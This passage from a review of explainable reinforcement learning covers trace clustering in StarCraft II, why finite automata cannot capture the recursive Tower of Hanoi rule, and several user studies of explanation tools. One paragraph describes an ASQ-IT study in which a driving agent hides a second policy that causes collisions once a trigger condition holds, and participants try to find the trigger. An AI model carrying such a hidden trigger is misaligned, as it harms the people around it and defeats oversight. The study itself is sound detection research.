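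*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) proposes sorting the traces into groups and then describing each group separately. The researchers tested this on battles in the computer game StarCraft II, where the agent commands a small army and has to destroy the enemy's command centre. On the way it can capture secondary buildings, including the Starport, which provides aircraft that the enemy can't shoot down. The researchers recorded 1,000 games by each of three players. A hand-written expert program destroyed the command centre in 52% of its games, a reinforcement-learning agent in 13% and a random player in 4%.

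Each trace lists 51 features at every step, such as whether the Starport is still standing or whether the ground troops are advancing. The method turns the trace into a long list of numbers. For features of the situation, it adds up how often each one occurs, with later occurrences counting for less. For actions, it measures how closely one follows another, so that their order matters. It then groups traces with similar lists and picks the number of groups that gives the clearest separation, which was four for both the expert and the learning agent. Sequeira and colleagues watched replays to see what the games in each group had in common:

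| Player | Games | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 245 | The way is blocked and there is no Starport; attacks on the ground and usually loses all its units |
| Expert | 224 | Stays where it is, or captures one secondary building and stops |
| Expert | 224 | The way is clear; attacks the command centre directly |
| Expert | 207 | Captures the Starport, then destroys the command centre from the air |
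| Learning agent | 535 | Often tries to capture a secondary building, then wanders about |
| Learning agent | 205 | Loses all its units while attacking a secondary building |
| Learning agent | 158 | Captures the Starport, then attacks from the air |
| Learning agent | 2 | Too few games to tell |

The next step describes each group in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, by filling in two templates. A condition-action formula means that a condition holds at some point and the agent then performs a certain action during most of the following steps. An action-goal formula means that the agent mostly performs a certain action until some condition becomes true. Both templates allow exceptions because an agent with some randomness would soon break a strict rule.

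Many formulas are true of almost any game, so the method compares each group with the random player. If a formula holds in a share *p* of the group's games and a smaller share *q* of the random player's games, its score is

$$D=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

A formula that holds in all of the group's games scores 0.69 if it also holds in half of the random games, and 3.0 if it holds in 5% of them. There were too many combinations to search for one formula that describes a complete strategy, so Sequeira and colleagues report the three best sets of short tactics for each group.

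The expert's strategy is known in advance, and the tactics matched its six hand-written rules well. In all 207 games of the Starport group, for example, the aircraft attacked the command centre until it was gone, which practically never happened in random play. But the expert follows the same list of rules in every game. Its groups differ largely because the games started from different scenarios, and the lists of numbers used for grouping include features of the scenario. The table could therefore show four strategies or one strategy with four branches, depending partly on how "strategy" is defined.

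The published results for two groups of the learning agent's games appear to have been swapped. A formula can hold in only 0%, 50% or 100% of a group of two games, yet the rates for that group include 85%, 96% and 99%. Every rate for the group of 205 games is exactly 50% or 100%. If the results were swapped, the tactic that Sequeira and colleagues attribute to the larger group, destroying a secondary building and then approaching the command centre, comes from just two games.

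They also interpret the wandering in the largest group as indecision, reasoning that a purposeful habit would have shown up as a tactic. This is plausible, but the search can find only patterns that fit its two templates and its list of features. Even a formula with a "goal" shows only what the agent's actions regularly led to. Such a formula couldn't distinguish agent A from agent B while the mark stayed on rod 3.

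Grouping whole games also can't separate two strategies that an agent uses within the same game. Sequeira and colleagues suggest cutting the traces at important decision points. But the random player may never reach those points, which would leave nothing to compare the pieces with.

The same approach would work with automata if a researcher learned one for each group of traces, but each automaton would have less data. If the researcher divided the recorded games evenly into four groups, Alergia's bound would double for nodes that every game passes through, so the algorithm would merge many nodes that it could have kept apart with the full set. The researcher would also have to match the groups from one checkpoint to the next, to see whether the agent's strategies have changed or only how often it uses each one.

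### One rule for every number of disks

People who understand the Tower of Hanoi can solve it with any number of disks by using a recursive rule. To move *n* disks from one rod to another, they use the rule to move the top *n* − 1 to the spare rod, move the largest disk, then use the rule again to move the other *n* − 1 onto it. In *bafbcdb*, *baf* moves the two smaller disks to the spare rod, *b* moves the largest disk and *cdb* moves the smaller two onto it. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

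No finite automaton can accept exactly these solutions for all sizes. Suppose one with ten states did. While reading the 15 moves of the four-disk solution, it must revisit a state within the first ten moves. The moves between the two visits form a loop that the automaton can repeat, so it also accepts a string with 1 to 10 extra moves, or 16 to 25 in total. But no shortest solution has that length, because the five-disk solution takes 31 moves.

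Adding states only postpones the problem. The gap between the lengths of consecutive solutions is 2ⁿ, which eventually exceeds any fixed number of states, while the loop can't be longer than that number. The set of solutions is therefore not a regular language. A context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves, isn't enough either, because the gaps between the lengths of the strings it generates can't keep growing.

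For any fixed number of disks n, a chain of 2ⁿ states is enough. One automaton can also describe recorded traces from three, four and six disks perfectly, because every finite set of strings is regular. A fidelity score on recorded traces therefore can't show that the general rule is missing.

The argument applies to automata that work with moves alone. A small automaton that also receives observations of the disks can solve the puzzle at every size. It moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move, always in the same direction round the three rods, and on every even-numbered move it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. If the stack starts on rod 1 and has to end on rod 3, the smallest disk goes first to rod 3 when the number of disks is odd and to rod 2 when it is even. The automaton needs to remember only this direction and whether the next move is odd-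 or even-numbered.

This alternating rule produces exactly the same moves as the recursive one, but it doesn't include the goal of clearing the way for the largest disk. An observer therefore can't tell from a player's moves which of the two rules the player is using.

A tabular agent trained on one size has learned neither rule. With three disks, its table covers 27 positions, none of which includes a fourth disk, so it couldn't begin the four-disk puzzle. An automaton without recursion therefore omits nothing that this agent has learned. A reader who knows the puzzle is more likely to make the mistake of recognising the recursive pattern in *bafbcdb* and crediting the agent with understanding it. Training separate agents on three, four and six disks wouldn't change this, because each would have its own table. Only an agent that can accept different numbers of disks could have learned a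 general rule, and the obvious test is to give it a size that wasn't used in training.

### What people learn from global explanations

Even a faithful description does not help people who misread it, and finding out whether they do requires experiments with participants. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could work out an agent's priorities. One study used a driving simulation, with 127 participants after screening, and the other used the game *Pacman*, with 159. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and changing lanes, participants had to decide which one the agent prioritized.

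The researchers compared two kinds of help. HIGHLIGHTS, a global summary, selects situations in which the agent's choice makes a large difference to its expected return. Reward decomposition is a local explanation that shows how much of each type of reward the agent expects. It requires an agent that learns a separate Q-function for each type and chooses its actions by the sum:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a)$$

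Participants saw either the HIGHLIGHTS situations or situations sampled at random from the agent's play. Half of the groups also saw a bar chart of the separate Q-values. These groups saw the situations as still images, and the others saw them as short videos.

The bar charts significantly improved people's answers in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in *Pacman*, and adding it to the charts brought no significant overall improvement. HIGHLIGHTS may have helped with agents whose priorities were close together. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55% of answers were right with the charts and HIGHLIGHTS, compared with 44% with the charts and random situations, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

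As the example of agents A and B suggests, people judged an agent's priorities better when they could see its expectations as well as its behaviour. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may have suited the task too well, because they show almost exactly what participants had to find out. The charts also require access to the agent before training, so they cannot be used on the closed systems that IKE-XAI is meant for.

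A *Pacman* agent trained with the ordinary rewards concentrated on normal pills, even though they earn the fewest points each, because the maze contains so many of them. Knowing the rewards alone wouldn't have been enough to predict this strategy.

### Letting people ask questions

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) lets users search recordings of an agent instead of choosing a summary for them. A user fills in drop-down menus to request, for example, clips in which a car starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4 while staying behind another car. The system translates the request into temporal logic and then into an automaton. The automaton reads a recording forwards to find the end of a matching clip, and a reversed version reads backwards to find the beginning. The automaton represents the user's question, not the agent's strategy, and the user sees only the videos.

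*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), the longer account, includes two user studies. In the first, 40 people without special training learned the system and answered six multiple-choice questions by matching queries with videos or descriptions. They did better than chance on every question, and about 90% answered correctly on four of the six. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring conditions on the middle of a clip. The second mistake matters for automata too, because they are meant to show how earlier steps affect later ones.

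In the second study, 13 graduate students examined an agent that actually contained two policies. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car just below it on the screen, then tried to cause collisions. The students had to find this trigger. They first guessed from two videos and then checked their guesses, eight with ASQ-IT and five with a series of HIGHLIGHTS clips. An exact answer earned 3 points and a partly correct one earned 1. At the guessing stage, students who included the exact trigger among several guesses earned 2 points.

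| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 5 |
| Average score for the first guesses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for the final answer | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Final answers with the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |

The numbers are too small to establish the clear advantage that Amitai and colleagues see for ASQ-IT. If both systems were equally good, chance alone would give ASQ-IT a lead at least this large in exact answers about 32% of the time. The HIGHLIGHTS group also started with better guesses, and some of its decline came from having to settle on a single answer.

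The students' comments while they worked are more informative. With ASQ-IT, they could ask for situations where their guess should fail, and six of the eight revised their first ideas. Users of HIGHLIGHTS complained that they couldn't find the clips they needed to rule anything out. An automaton on paper has the same drawback, because a reader with a new question can't use it to see a situation outside the recordings.

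### Approval is not understanding

*Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what an automaton does, because its method condenses sequences of actions into a shorter description. The researchers recorded StarCraft games played by teams of four tanks and stored them in a neural network that groups similar events. The method then combines neighbouring time steps, keeps the significant events and removes repetitions. It reduced one winning game of 254 steps to a list of 26 entries, such as moving north or attacking a particular enemy.

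In an online survey, people watched games with and without these explanations and rated how clear, useful and satisfying the explanations were. Overall agreement was 86.67% for a simple battle and 83.33% for a longer mission. The paper doesn't report how many people took part. Nobody had to predict a move or identify a strategy, and high ratings are weak evidence of understanding. In the *Pacman* study by Septon and colleagues, people given bar charts identified the agent's priorities much better than people given HIGHLIGHTS videos, but both groups were about equally satisfied.

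None of these studies showed participants an automaton, so they didn't test whether people can understand a strategy from one. Participants in the CAPS study did read a diagram of states and arrows, but its verbal labels probably made it easier to understand than a diagram whose states summarise past moves.

A direct test could give one group of people the automata from two checkpoints and another group videos of the same games. Both groups would describe what had changed and predict the agent's next moves. The test should also include a question that the recordings can't answer, such as where agent B will build its stack after the mark has moved. A reader who understood the automaton would reply that it doesn't show this.
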